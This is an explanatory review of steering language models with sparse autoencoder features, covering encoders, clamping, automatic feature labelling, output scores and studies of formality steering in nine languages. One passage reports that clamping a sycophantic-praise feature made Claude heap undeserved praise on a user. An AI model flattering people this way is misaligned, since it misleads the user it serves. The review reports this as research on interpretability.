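# Steering Language Models with Sparse Autoencoder Features, and How Reliably Features for Style Are Isolated

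## What is a sparse autoencoder, and how does one of its features steer a model?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rebuilds that activity out of separate parts called features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a famous bridge, a bug in code or flattery. Turning a feature up or down while the language model is running can change the text it produces, and researchers call this steering.

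Steering could let a developer change the style of a model's answers without retraining the model. Style means how something is said rather than what is said, and includes tone, formality, length, layout, spelling and dialect. A common claim is that stylistic properties are easier to pick out as features than complex behaviours, such as refusing a harmful request or flattering the user, which depend on judging a situation. To assess this claim, we need to know what a feature is, what steering does inside a model, and how to decide whether a property has its own feature.

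### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The model processes its input through a stack of layers to make each prediction; Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, has 42. Most language models are transformers, in which each layer has an attention part that brings in information from earlier tokens and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that processes each token's position separately.

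At every layer, the model holds a list of numbers, called the activation, for each token. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the list is 4,096 numbers long. Each layer computes a result from the activation and adds it to the activation. The running total is called the residual stream. Steering is possible because a change made to the stream at layer 20, for example, is carried forward into the input of layer 21 and all later layers.

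In these models, information flows only forward through the text. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with the sentences "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". At the token "bar", the model has no information to distinguish the two meanings, because the words that do so come later. Similarly, spelling doesn't show that a text is British until the first word that British and American writers spell differently.

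### Concepts as directions

Individual neurons in a model tend to respond to several unrelated things, so a single number in an activation usually doesn't stand for one concept. SAEs rest on two hypotheses about how models store concepts instead.

The linear representation hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. If an activation had only two numbers, it would be a point on a sheet of paper, and a concept would be an arrow drawn from the origin. The further the point lies along the arrow, the more strongly the concept is present. In older work on word vectors, for example, "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". Researchers mean different things by the hypothesis. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes a weak reading, in which each concept only has its own direction, from a stricter one, in which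 concepts also add together and scale as arrows do.

Under the superposition hypothesis, a model also represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A sheet of paper has room for two arrows at right angles, and a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for 4,096, but the larger space can hold far more if the arrows only have to be nearly at right angles. Concepts stored this way interfere with each other, so one that is present also looks like a faint trace of others. The interference stays low as long as few concepts are present at once, which is why sparsity matters. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues, gave examples of very small networks that store features in this way. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real models, but were much less certain that the geometry they had found would.

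Researchers now dispute both hypotheses. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) rejects the strong claim that every feature is a clean, universal direction as "almost certainly false". In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) acknowledge counterexamples to superposition but keep it as a useful framework.

### Encoder, decoder and training loss

If the hypotheses are roughly right, an activation is the sum of a few directions from a very long list, and the task is to recover the list. An SAE attempts this in two steps. Its encoder turns the activation x into one number per feature:

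f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a table of learned weights with one row for each feature, b_enc is a set of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result for feature i, written fᵢ(x), is that feature's activation value. The decoder then rebuilds the original activation:

x̂ = b_dec + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_M(x)d_M

Each dᵢ is a decoder direction, the vector that feature i contributes to the rebuilt activation, and researchers use it for steering. The number of features M is much larger than the length of x. For Qwen3-8B, a typical SAE has about 64,000 features, while x has 4,096 numbers.

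Training adjusts all the weights to make a loss as small as possible. In the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used at the AI company Anthropic, the loss for one activation is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x)‖d₁‖ + f₂(x)‖d₂‖ + … + f_M(x)‖d_M‖)

The squared distance penalises a bad copy. The sum in brackets, known as the L1 penalty, penalises active features, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Each feature value is multiplied by the length of its direction because the network could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions to match. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the originals.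 For 82% of the features checked in the smallest SAE, no neuron in the model had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, which suggests that the SAE was not simply recovering individual neurons.

The loss has no term for meaning. A feature for formality will appear only if it helps to rebuild activations using few active features, and a person or another language model must then recognise and label it. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) calls what the SAE has learned a "latent", to avoid assuming that it matches a concept the language model uses.

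Later designs change how the SAE enforces sparsity. The L1 penalty grows with the size of each feature's activation, so L1-trained SAEs systematically underestimate how strongly features are present. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest feature values on each token, setting the others to zero. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature and set values below it to zero, leaving larger values unchanged. Their loss penalizes the number of active features (an L0 penalty) instead of the sum of their values, and that number can vary from token to token. He and colleagues point out that TopK can set a feature to zero just because others are stronger, so they convert their TopK SAEs to use a threshold after training. This could matter for style, since a tone that is faintly present throughout a text may be zeroed wherever features for the topic are stronger, though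 He and colleagues did not test this.

### Adding a direction and clamping a feature

The simplest way to steer is to add a multiple of the decoder direction to the activation:

x′ = x + αdᵢ

The number α is the steering strength, which turns the feature up when positive and down when negative. Researchers sometimes combine several features into one direction. *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) weights the directions of a few features for a language by their average activation, adds them, scales the sum to length one, and multiplies it by α.

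Clamping fixes the feature's activation value instead. Jørgensen and Hansen write the procedure, which they take from Templeton and colleagues, in three steps. They compute the reconstruction error e = x − x̂, the part of the activation that the SAE has failed to capture. They then replace fᵢ(x) with a chosen value c and leave every other feature alone. Finally they decode the edited list and add e back. Without that last step, the intervention would also delete everything the SAE had missed, which in the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs could be up to about a third of the variance. With the error restored, the other terms cancel and clamping reduces to

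x′ = x + (c − fᵢ(x))dᵢ

So clamping is also a form of adding, with a strength that adjusts itself on each token to how active the feature already was.

A toy example with two-number activations shows the difference. Suppose an SAE has three features, with invented labels and these directions: British spelling (1, 0), cooking (−0.6, 0.8), and law (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same three directions as its weights, with an offset of −0.2 for each feature, and the decoder has no offset. The model is reading a recipe, and its activation is x = (−1, 2).

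For British spelling, the encoder computes −1 − 0.2 = −1.2, which ReLU turns into 0. For cooking it computes 0.6 + 1.6 − 0.2 = 2, and for law it computes 0.6 − 1.6 − 0.2 = −1.2, which also becomes 0, so only cooking is active. The decoder returns 2 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−1.2, 1.6), which leaves an error of (0.2, 0.4). With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.2 from the squared error plus 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 from the active feature.

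Now steer with the number 3, either as the strength α or as the clamped value c:

| Feature | Value before steering | After adding 3 × its direction | After clamping it to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British spelling | 0 | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Cooking | 2 | (−2.8, 4.4) | (−1.6, 2.8) |

Both methods give the same result for the inactive feature. Clamping sets the list to (3, 2, 0), which decodes to (1.8, 1.6), and restoring the error gives (2, 2), the same as adding. For cooking, which is already at 2, clamping to 3 contributes only 1, whereas adding contributes the full 3. The methods also differ when suppressing a feature. Clamping to 0 leaves a token unchanged if the feature was not active on it, but adding a negative multiple of the direction moves every token backwards along it, even where the feature was inactive.

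The example also shows interference between features. For the steered activation (2, 2), the encoder outputs 1.8 for British spelling instead of 3, and its output for cooking drops from 2 to 0.2. This happens because the two features' arrows point partly in opposite directions. Any two features usually overlap much less in thousands of dimensions, but each feature in a real SAE can overlap with thousands or millions of others.

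Steering strengths are hard to compare across studies because the studies use different scales. Templeton and colleagues express a clamped value as a multiple of the highest activation they observed for that feature. They typically tried multiples from −10 to 10, and at around 100 the model tended to produce nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. Jørgensen and Hansen tried raw values from 100 to 575 and chose the best one for each feature. A strength that works for one feature may do nothing for another. Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, reported in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that some features steered reliably while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. Goodfire guessed that some concepts are spread over several layers, so an SAE at one layer captures only part of them. Its researchers also noticed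 that preventing a behaviour frequently took several features, although one was normally enough to increase it.

### From the Golden Gate Bridge to open feature sets

Steering with SAE features became widely known in May 2024, when Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When Templeton and colleagues clamped this feature to 10 times its maximum activation, Claude described itself as the bridge. Two days after the paper came out, Anthropic put a version of the model online for 24 hours with the feature turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), this version would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

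The demonstration was strong evidence that a single feature can change what a model writes, but weaker evidence that features make good controls, since most replies turned to the bridge whether or not it was relevant. The researchers also found features for complex behaviours. When they clamped one for sycophantic praise to 5 times its maximum, Claude heaped praise on someone who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". The researchers chose these individual examples and did not give a success rate across many prompts.

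Claude 3 Sonnet's weights were never public, so outside researchers work with SAEs for open models. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in 2024, with more than 400 SAEs and over 30 million features, many of them probably overlapping. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers the Gemma 3 models, with each SAE also adapted to the chat version of the model. Zhengfu He and colleagues trained 256 SAEs on Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) added SAEs for seven of Alibaba's models.

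| Feature set | Models | Features per SAE | Sparsity rule | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, some layers of 27B | about 16,000 to 1 million | JumpReLU | Lieberum and colleagues |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | about 32,000 or 128,000 | TopK, converted to JumpReLU | He and colleagues |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3: 270M to 27B | about 16,000 to 1 million | JumpReLU | McDougall and colleagues |
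| Qwen-Scope | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | about 32,000 to 128,000 | TopK, K = 50 or 100 | Qwen Team |

The text an SAE is trained on may matter for style. Goodfire found that SAEs trained on chat conversations gave more useful features for steering a chatbot than SAEs trained on web text. It conjectured that features that make the model respond in a certain style activate on the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. Most SAEs in Qwen-Scope are for base models, which have had no chat training, but *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides SAEs for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends looking for behavioural traits in Gemma 3 with residual-stream SAEs that have about 262,000 features, of which 30 to 60 are active at a time.

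Qwen-Scope also demonstrates style steering with a single example. The Qwen Team asked a model to continue a story in modern Chinese and amplified a feature for classical Chinese. The continuation shifted to a classical literary style and kept to the direction of the story. One example without scores doesn't show how often the feature would work on other stories.

### Four tests of whether a property is isolated

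We should call a property isolated only if its feature passes tests of coverage, control, selectivity and repeatability. A convincing label and one good example are not enough. British spelling is a useful case to consider because anyone can check the result.

Coverage means that the feature fires on most instances of the property. A feature for British spelling should fire on "colour", "centre", "travelled" and "defence". If it fires only on words in "-our", it detects that ending rather than British spelling in general. Statisticians call the share of instances on which a feature fires its recall. Its precision is the share of its firings in which the property is present. Templeton and colleagues checked precision by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate the passages on which a feature fired. They had more trouble measuring recall, because it is hard to produce an unbiased sample of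 texts about a concept. A feature's label can therefore be well supported even if the feature misses most instances of the property.

Features specific to English may be hard to isolate. When Wong and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B for features specific to one language, they found fewer for English than for the other languages, and removing them barely affected the model's predictions on English text. They suggest that English is entangled with the model's general concepts. This finding is about whole languages, so it is only indirect evidence about British spelling.

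Control means that steering the feature changes the property. Turning the feature up should make the model write "colour" where it would have written "color", and turning it down should do the reverse. Measuring coverage cannot replace this test. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that, in experiments where the true features were known in advance, a unit that never fired for a feature could still steer it with high specificity. A researcher who searches only among the features that fire on British texts might therefore miss the one that best controls spelling.

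Selectivity means that little else changes. Suppose the steered model writes "colour" but also replaces "elevator" with "lift", quotes prices in pounds and mentions London. The feature then probably represents Britain in general, not just British spelling. Detecting this requires comparing the meaning, length and accuracy of answers with and without steering, because a count of British spellings would miss it. Golden Gate Claude would easily pass a test of control but fail a test of selectivity.

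A result is repeatable if it holds across autoencoders, layers, prompts and steering strengths. Changing only the size of the SAE can affect the result. Templeton and colleagues found that a "San Francisco" feature in their smallest SAE corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. A British-spelling feature could split in the same way, into one feature for "-our", another for "-ise" and so on, each too narrow to pass the coverage test. Prompts and strengths are easier to vary. A feature that turns "color" into "colour" in a recipe should also do so in a job application, and a slightly lower or higher strength should not undo the effect.

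## What do the features represent, and how are they labelled?

Researchers work out what a feature represents mainly from the text that activates it. Published examples range from features for a single word to features for flattery, and most have a short label written by a language model. Anyone who searches an SAE for a style starts from these labels. But the labels often miss properties spread over a whole passage, and they are of little use for predicting what will happen when someone increases the feature's activation.

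### From single words to flattery

The simplest features respond to one word. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes features in the Gemma 2 models for "hair", "primary" and "contact", and one for forms of "have" whose associated words include the Dutch "hebben" and the Italian "hanno".

Some features track grammar and punctuation. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained tiny transformers on artificial languages whose rules were all known. Their SAEs had a feature for each part of speech in a simple fragment of English, and features that linked each closing bracket to its opening one.

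Many features in Claude 3 Sonnet represent topics or people. Templeton and colleagues found features for brain science, Richard Feynman and Margaret Thatcher. They also found one for transport infrastructure, which fired on trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes.

No list of words could capture the most abstract features. One fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, similar bugs in two other programming languages, and division by zero, but not on typos in English prose. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to a high value, the model reported an error in code that had none. Another feature fired on the names of functions that perform addition, even those that did so only by calling another function. The feature for sycophantic praise is similarly abstract.

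An SAE doesn't have a feature for everything the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. They also found that a chemical element, city, animal or food was much more likely to have its own feature if its name was common in the training text. They estimate that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion working features. Formal prose is common enough to have a feature by this estimate, but a rare dialect might not be. However, the estimate comes from concepts with one-word names and may not apply to style.

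A model can also represent a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Several features could combine to represent a style in the same way.

### How a language model labels a feature

SAEs have too many features to label by hand. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built a pipeline that labels them in three steps for about $200 per million features.

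The pipeline first runs about 10 million tokens of web text through the model, in passages of 256 tokens, and records where each feature fires. In one Gemma 2 9B SAE with about 131,000 features, 15% never fired. With passages of 1,024 tokens, that share fell to 5%, so passage length affects which features can be labelled.

For each feature, a second language model then reads 40 excerpts on which the feature fired, each 32 tokens long (roughly two dozen English words), with the active tokens marked. The model looks for a common pattern and writes a short description. For example, one feature fired on "return", "circle back", "retreat" and "regression", and the model described it as firing on prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal.

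The last step is to score the description by testing how well a scoring model can use it to predict where the feature fires. In a test called detection, the model is given whole excerpts and picks out the ones in which the feature fired. In another, called fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the model predicts whether the feature fired on those tokens.

The two tests catch different mistakes. For example, a feature might fire on the word "will", but only in legal documents. The label "the word 'will'" would do well in fuzzing, because the marks fall on that word. It would do worse in detection, because the scoring model would also pick out excerpts containing "will" from recipes and football reports.

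The label also depends on which excerpts are chosen. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the excerpts with the strongest activations were precise but didn't describe the feature's weaker activations. Sampling evenly across all strengths could make the label too vague to be useful. A feature's weak activations often differ from its strong ones. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature activates strongly on the bridge and weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

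Automatic labels can be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) used GPT-4o to label the features that best separated the two classes in a range of datasets. Some labels fitted. For instance, the best feature for a task about whether historical figures were male fired on references to women. Other labels were incorrect, and some of the features seemed unrelated to the dataset's meaning. Scores for automatic labels are also uncertain. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) argues that the wording of the labelling prompt probably affects them, and proposes two ways to assess features without written descriptions.

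### Why labels lean towards single words

The labelling bias that matters most for style is towards individual tokens. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) took the concepts for *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering methods, from labels on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features. They concede that the labelling there is "often skewed towards token-level concepts and misses high-level abstractions", and that this partly explains the poor scores of SAEs on the benchmark.

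The labelling procedure helps explain the bias. Marks on individual tokens direct attention to those tokens, and an excerpt of two dozen words is too short to show much of a pattern that develops over a paragraph. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to do poorly at describing features that stay active over longer stretches of text, and they leave those features to future work.

If no label mentions a style, that is only weak evidence that the SAE has no feature for it. Suppose a feature for formal register fired most strongly on "hereby" and "pursuant". A labelling model would see dozens of short excerpts containing those words and might reasonably label the feature "legal terms". Someone searching the labels for "formal tone" would miss it.

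One remedy is to change the labelling model's input. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses ten documents on which the feature fires and ten on which it doesn't, and its prompt tells the labelling model to consider the text before the marked tokens as well. This should help with features whose activation depends on earlier words, but it may help less with tone, which can depend on choices throughout a document. Jørgensen and Hansen avoid the public labels by choosing and labelling features with supervised data.

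### Features that detect and features that promote

Even an accurate label of this kind describes only the input that activates the feature. Turning up a feature that activates on adjectives won't necessarily make the model write adjectives.

Menon and colleagues tested this by clamping their adjective feature to a range of positive and negative values while the model generated sentences. The proportion of adjectives barely changed. They also found a feature, in a language of arithmetic expressions, that fired when exactly one more expression was needed to complete the sequence. Clamping it had no effect either, and when four more expressions were needed, the model still wrote four. These results show that a feature can detect a property without controlling it, but the models had only two layers, so the results don't show how often this happens in a large model.

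The opposite also occurs. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that made the model write words associated with reputation. It fired wherever such words were likely to come next, so no simple description fitted the text on which it fired. They call this an output feature.

Arad and colleagues measure both roles with two scores. They start by finding the tokens that a feature's decoder direction favours. At the end of its computation, a language model converts the activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Arad and colleagues apply this conversion directly to the decoder direction, a technique known as the logit lens, and keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens.

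The input score compares this list with the tokens on which the feature fires. From each of 20 to 100 sentences that activate the feature strongly, they take the token with the highest activation:

input score = (number of these tokens that are in the top-20 list) / (number of these tokens)

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and turn the feature up strongly. They then look at whichever token from the list the model now ranks highest as the next token. If that token has rank r and probability p, in a vocabulary of V tokens, they compute

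P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P with steering − P without steering

A feature for "primary" in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. At a high steering strength, it made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. The factor (1 − r/V) is never above 1, so steering must have given one of the feature's words a probability of at least 81%. At a well-chosen strength, steering with this feature made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

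Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 6,800 in total. Most features were near zero on at least one of the scores. High input scores were typical in the first half of the layers, and high output scores were typical in the last third. Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both.

The few features with high scores on both often steered the model unhelpfully. They tended to promote words that commonly appear next to the concept, rather than the concept itself. For example, turning up the "contact" feature made the model write "lenses" over and over.

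### Selecting features by their effect on the output

Researchers can use the output score to discard features before steering. Arad and colleagues generated 50 short texts while steering with each feature and counted how many words from the feature's top-20 list appeared. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text with all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 when they kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9. Discarding features at random gave no significant improvement. Choosing late layers raised the average to about 0.8, and filtering by output score improved the results there as well.

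They also tried the filter on AxBench, where an LLM judge gives each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low.

| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun by Arad and colleagues without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
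| Only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but they are comparing their filtered scores with the figures that Wu and colleagues published. Compared with their own rerun, the filter improved the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. They suggest that the rerun scored higher than the published figures because it used different instructions, or because the LLM judge is unstable.

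Filtering removes features that fail to steer, along with their concepts, rather than repairing them. If the only feature for formality had a low output score, removing it would raise the average but leave us with no feature for controlling formality.

The output score may also suit some styles better than others. A feature for British spelling could promote a clear set of tokens, such as "colour" and "favourite". A feature for short answers or a warm tone might change the text without promoting any fixed set of words, so the score could understate its effect. This is a conjecture, since Arad and colleagues did not test styles.

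Ranking features by other statistics has similar problems. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compared several selection methods on three tasks, including sentiment. It reports that adding more of the top-ranked features did not consistently improve steering with any method, because features that had little effect or were even harmful eventually outweighed the useful ones.

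### Do more interpretable autoencoders steer better?

*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether SAEs whose features are easier to describe are also better for steering, as they should be if labels are a good guide to steering. It uses 90 SAEs, with 30 trained on each of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B. The 30 SAEs for each model combine five designs with six levels of sparsity.

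A language model described 1,000 features from each SAE and then predicted which unseen passages would activate them. The interpretability score was the share of correct predictions. The steering score came from applying the AxBench method to 100 of the described features, chosen at random. Each feature was used to steer answers to ten instructions at six strengths. Half of the instructions were used to choose the best strength, and the other half to calculate the score.

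They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the more interpretable SAE in every pair also steers better, −1 if it always steers worse, and 0 if there is no relationship. The result was 0.298, which means that, ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was strongest, at 0.54, among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, and there was no clear relationship among those with 160 or more. Jørgensen and Hansen, by contrast, found evidence that high sparsity may not be crucial for steering with interpretable features.

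Wang and colleagues then asked whether weak features were hiding a stronger relationship. They selected features by how much turning them up changed the probability of the model's most likely next token, regardless of which token it was. On the 0-to-2 scale, this raised the average steering score on each model:

| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
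| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in token probability | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but this is the difference in percentage points between the two methods' gains over the unselected features. A direct comparison of the scores in the table shows that their method is 41%, 37% and 13% better. They also tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the best, which may have inflated the result.

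After this selection, τ fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Once the SAEs were reduced to their best steering features, the interpretability score no longer helped predict which SAEs would steer better. But this compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't directly show that a well-labelled feature steers no better than a badly labelled one from the same SAE. A convincing label is a reasonable place to start when looking for a style feature, but the only way to tell whether the feature works is to steer with it.

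### Writing habits in generated books

In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) searched for features behind recurring writing habits in fiction. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 public-domain books, then trained an SAE with 82,944 features on its activations. To avoid listing only the habits they expected, they had a language model read 3,600 generated samples and propose labels for recurring patterns. Merging duplicates left 1,632 labels.

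A language model then marked the words in the samples that expressed each label, and the researchers looked for features that fired on or near those words. Next, a language model renamed each promising feature using the passages on which it fired, often replacing a broad genre label with a more specific description.

Zierstek and colleagues tested whether a feature affected the output by comparing pairs of possible next words in a passage. For example, a feature for danger should favour "danger" over "comfort". They removed the feature and measured how much the matching word's advantage fell. This drop is the support score, measured in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. They then checked the surrounding text, rejected features that mostly responded to formatting or other unrelated patterns, and kept six writing mechanisms, some of which combine several features.

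| Mechanism | Passages tested | Share supporting the name | Mean support score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conflict | 24 | 79% | +0.847 |
| Immediate threat | 24 | 83% | +0.527 |
| Investigation of a hidden truth | 32 | 62% | +0.142 |
| Survival at a cost | 64 | 61% | +0.138 |
| Secret or uncanny discovery | 32 | 44% | +0.018 |
| Broad explanatory prose | 216 | 53% | +0.016 |

A support score of 0.847 means the feature more than doubled the odds of the matching word relative to its alternative. The bottom two mechanisms had almost no average effect. The one for secret discovery favoured "secret" over "ordinary", but it also favoured "romance" over "conspiracy", the opposite of what its name suggests.

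The two strongest mechanisms, conflict and danger, concern what happens in a story. Broad explanatory prose, the closest to a style, had the weakest effect, although far more passages supported it than any other mechanism. Zierstek and colleagues describe it as a recurring mode of writing that doesn't behave like a single concept. They tested only one next word at a time, so a feature that changes the tone of a whole page through many small choices could score poorly.

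## Can features control tone, formality and length?

The evidence is best for formality. *A Universal Vibe?* (Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein, 2026) found features for informal register in Gemma-2-9B-IT, the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and used them to change how formally the model wrote in nine languages. Tests of length are fewer and weaker, and there seems to be no published test of a feature for a warm or encouraging tone. Two other groups have used SAEs to imitate the whole style of a translator or an individual user, which combines many properties.

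### Finding features for informal register

If the informal texts contain "dude" and the formal ones don't, a search for informal features may only find a feature for the word "dude". Kialy and colleagues avoided this by using words that have both a literal and a slang sense, such as "fire", which can mean flames or, in slang, that something is excellent. They collected 8,621 uses of such words from subtitles, social media and other text written by people, covering 130 words in English, 18 in Hebrew and 15 in Russian. GPT-4o-mini labelled the uses that didn't already have a label. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, at least 92% of the uses it had labelled as slang were slang.

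They then ran the sentences through the model and recorded which features fired on the target word. They did this at layers 9 and 20, using Gemma Scope SAEs with 131,072 features each. Every feature received a score for each language:

Δᵢ = P(fᵢ > 0 | slang) − P(fᵢ > 0 | literal)

This is the share of slang tokens on which feature i fires, minus the same share for literal tokens. The table shows these shares for the two features at layer 20 with the highest average scores.

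| Feature | English: slang / literal | Hebrew: slang / literal | Russian: slang / literal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35440 | 59.9% / 7.8% | 24.0% / 2.8% | 28.8% / 1.3% |
| 93521 | 40.7% / 1.0% | 13.4% / 0.3% | 43.0% / 1.0% |

Feature 93521 is the best all-round detector of slang. With the three languages pooled, it almost never fires on a literal use (precision 0.966), but it misses about three in four slang tokens (recall 0.240). Recall is low partly because roughly three-fifths of the slang tokens are Hebrew, and the feature fires on only 13% of those. Even in English, it misses 59% of slang tokens.

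Other features have high recall but much lower precision, such as feature 26379, which fires on more than 85% of slang tokens. High recall is easy to achieve here, because a feature that fired on every token would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.41, the share of tokens that are slang. No single feature combined high precision with high recall, so none passes the coverage test on its own.

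The researchers next compared the 100 highest-scoring features in each language. Nine features at layer 9 and ten at layer 20 appeared on all three lists. To see how much overlap chance would produce, they shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times and repeated the comparison. The shuffles produced 0.74 shared features on average and seven at most, so the shared features reflect a real similarity between slang in the three languages. But of the 250 different features on the three lists at layer 20, 210 appeared in only one language.

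The ten shared features at layer 20 also point in slightly similar directions. Their average cosine similarity is 0.152, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. That is 7.8 times their typical similarity to random features, but low enough that they are clearly separate features rather than copies of one.

It is less certain that these features represent register. Comparing two senses of a word keeps the word constant, but not its meaning. Slang uses of "fire" and "sick" often express approval, so a feature for enthusiastic praise could also score well. Kialy and colleagues acknowledge that the slang and literal uses can differ in meaning, topic and emotion, and describe the features as strongly associated with informal register rather than as a pure representation of it. The words that the decoder directions favour are inconclusive evidence. About half the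 shared features favour recognisably informal words, such as "dudes", "vibes" and "dope", and the other half show no clear pattern. Feature 93521 also favours "awesome" and "coolest", which would fit praise as well as slang.

### Steering formality in nine languages

To steer the model, the researchers averaged the decoder directions of the ten shared features at layer 20 and scaled the result to length one. They added this direction to the residual stream at every generated token, using six strengths from −150 to 100, where positive strengths should make the text more informal. The model completed 20 openings, such as "I think that", in each of nine languages, six of which had not been used to find the features. GPT-4o-mini then rated the formality of every completion from 0 to 1.

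| Language | Used to find the features? | Correlation of strength with formality | Variance explained | Correlation of LLM judge with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | yes | −0.51 | 26% | 0.77 |
| Hebrew | yes | −0.40 | 16% | 0.47 |
| Russian | yes | −0.51 | 26% | 0.37 |
| German | no | −0.46 | 21% | 0.80 |
| Japanese | no | −0.51 | 26% | not checked |
| Hindi | no | −0.43 | 18% | not checked |
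| Thai | no | −0.50 | 25% | not checked |
| Georgian | no | −0.33 | 11% | not checked |
| Amharic | no | −0.44 | 19% | not checked |

Formality fell in every language as steering strength rose, which is basic evidence that the features control it. They worked about as well in Japanese and Thai as in English, so they probably do more than promote particular English slang words. Given the opening "In my opinion, the movie was", informal steering produced "so good" in English and slang in Russian and Hebrew.

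A straight-line relationship with steering strength explains at most about a quarter of the variation in formality (the square of the correlation). The rest comes from sources such as differences between the openings, some of which were already casual ("Yo, that party was"), and errors by the judge. A straight line also fits imperfectly because the effect was concentrated at the informal end. Across the six new languages, average formality fell from 0.548 at the most formal setting to 0.245 at the most informal. Steering can therefore shift the average formality of many texts by a useful amount, but strength alone poorly predicts how formal any one text will be.

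The correlation also depends on which steering strengths the researchers tried. In a separate test with strengths of −150, 0 and 150, the same features gave a correlation of −0.79 in English instead of −0.51. Extreme strengths produce more extreme scores, which makes the relationship look stronger. In that test, average formality in English fell from 0.615 at −150 to about 0.42 without steering and 0.165 at 150. A strength of 150 isn't practical, because perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, rises sharply beyond 100.

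The same test included a control that many steering studies lack, in which the researchers built five other directions, each from ten random features, and steered with them at the same strengths. The average correlation for these directions was 0.006 in English and −0.060 in German, and formality stayed close to its unsteered level. So the original effect doesn't come simply from disturbing the model, and the judge wasn't just mistaking damaged text for informal text.

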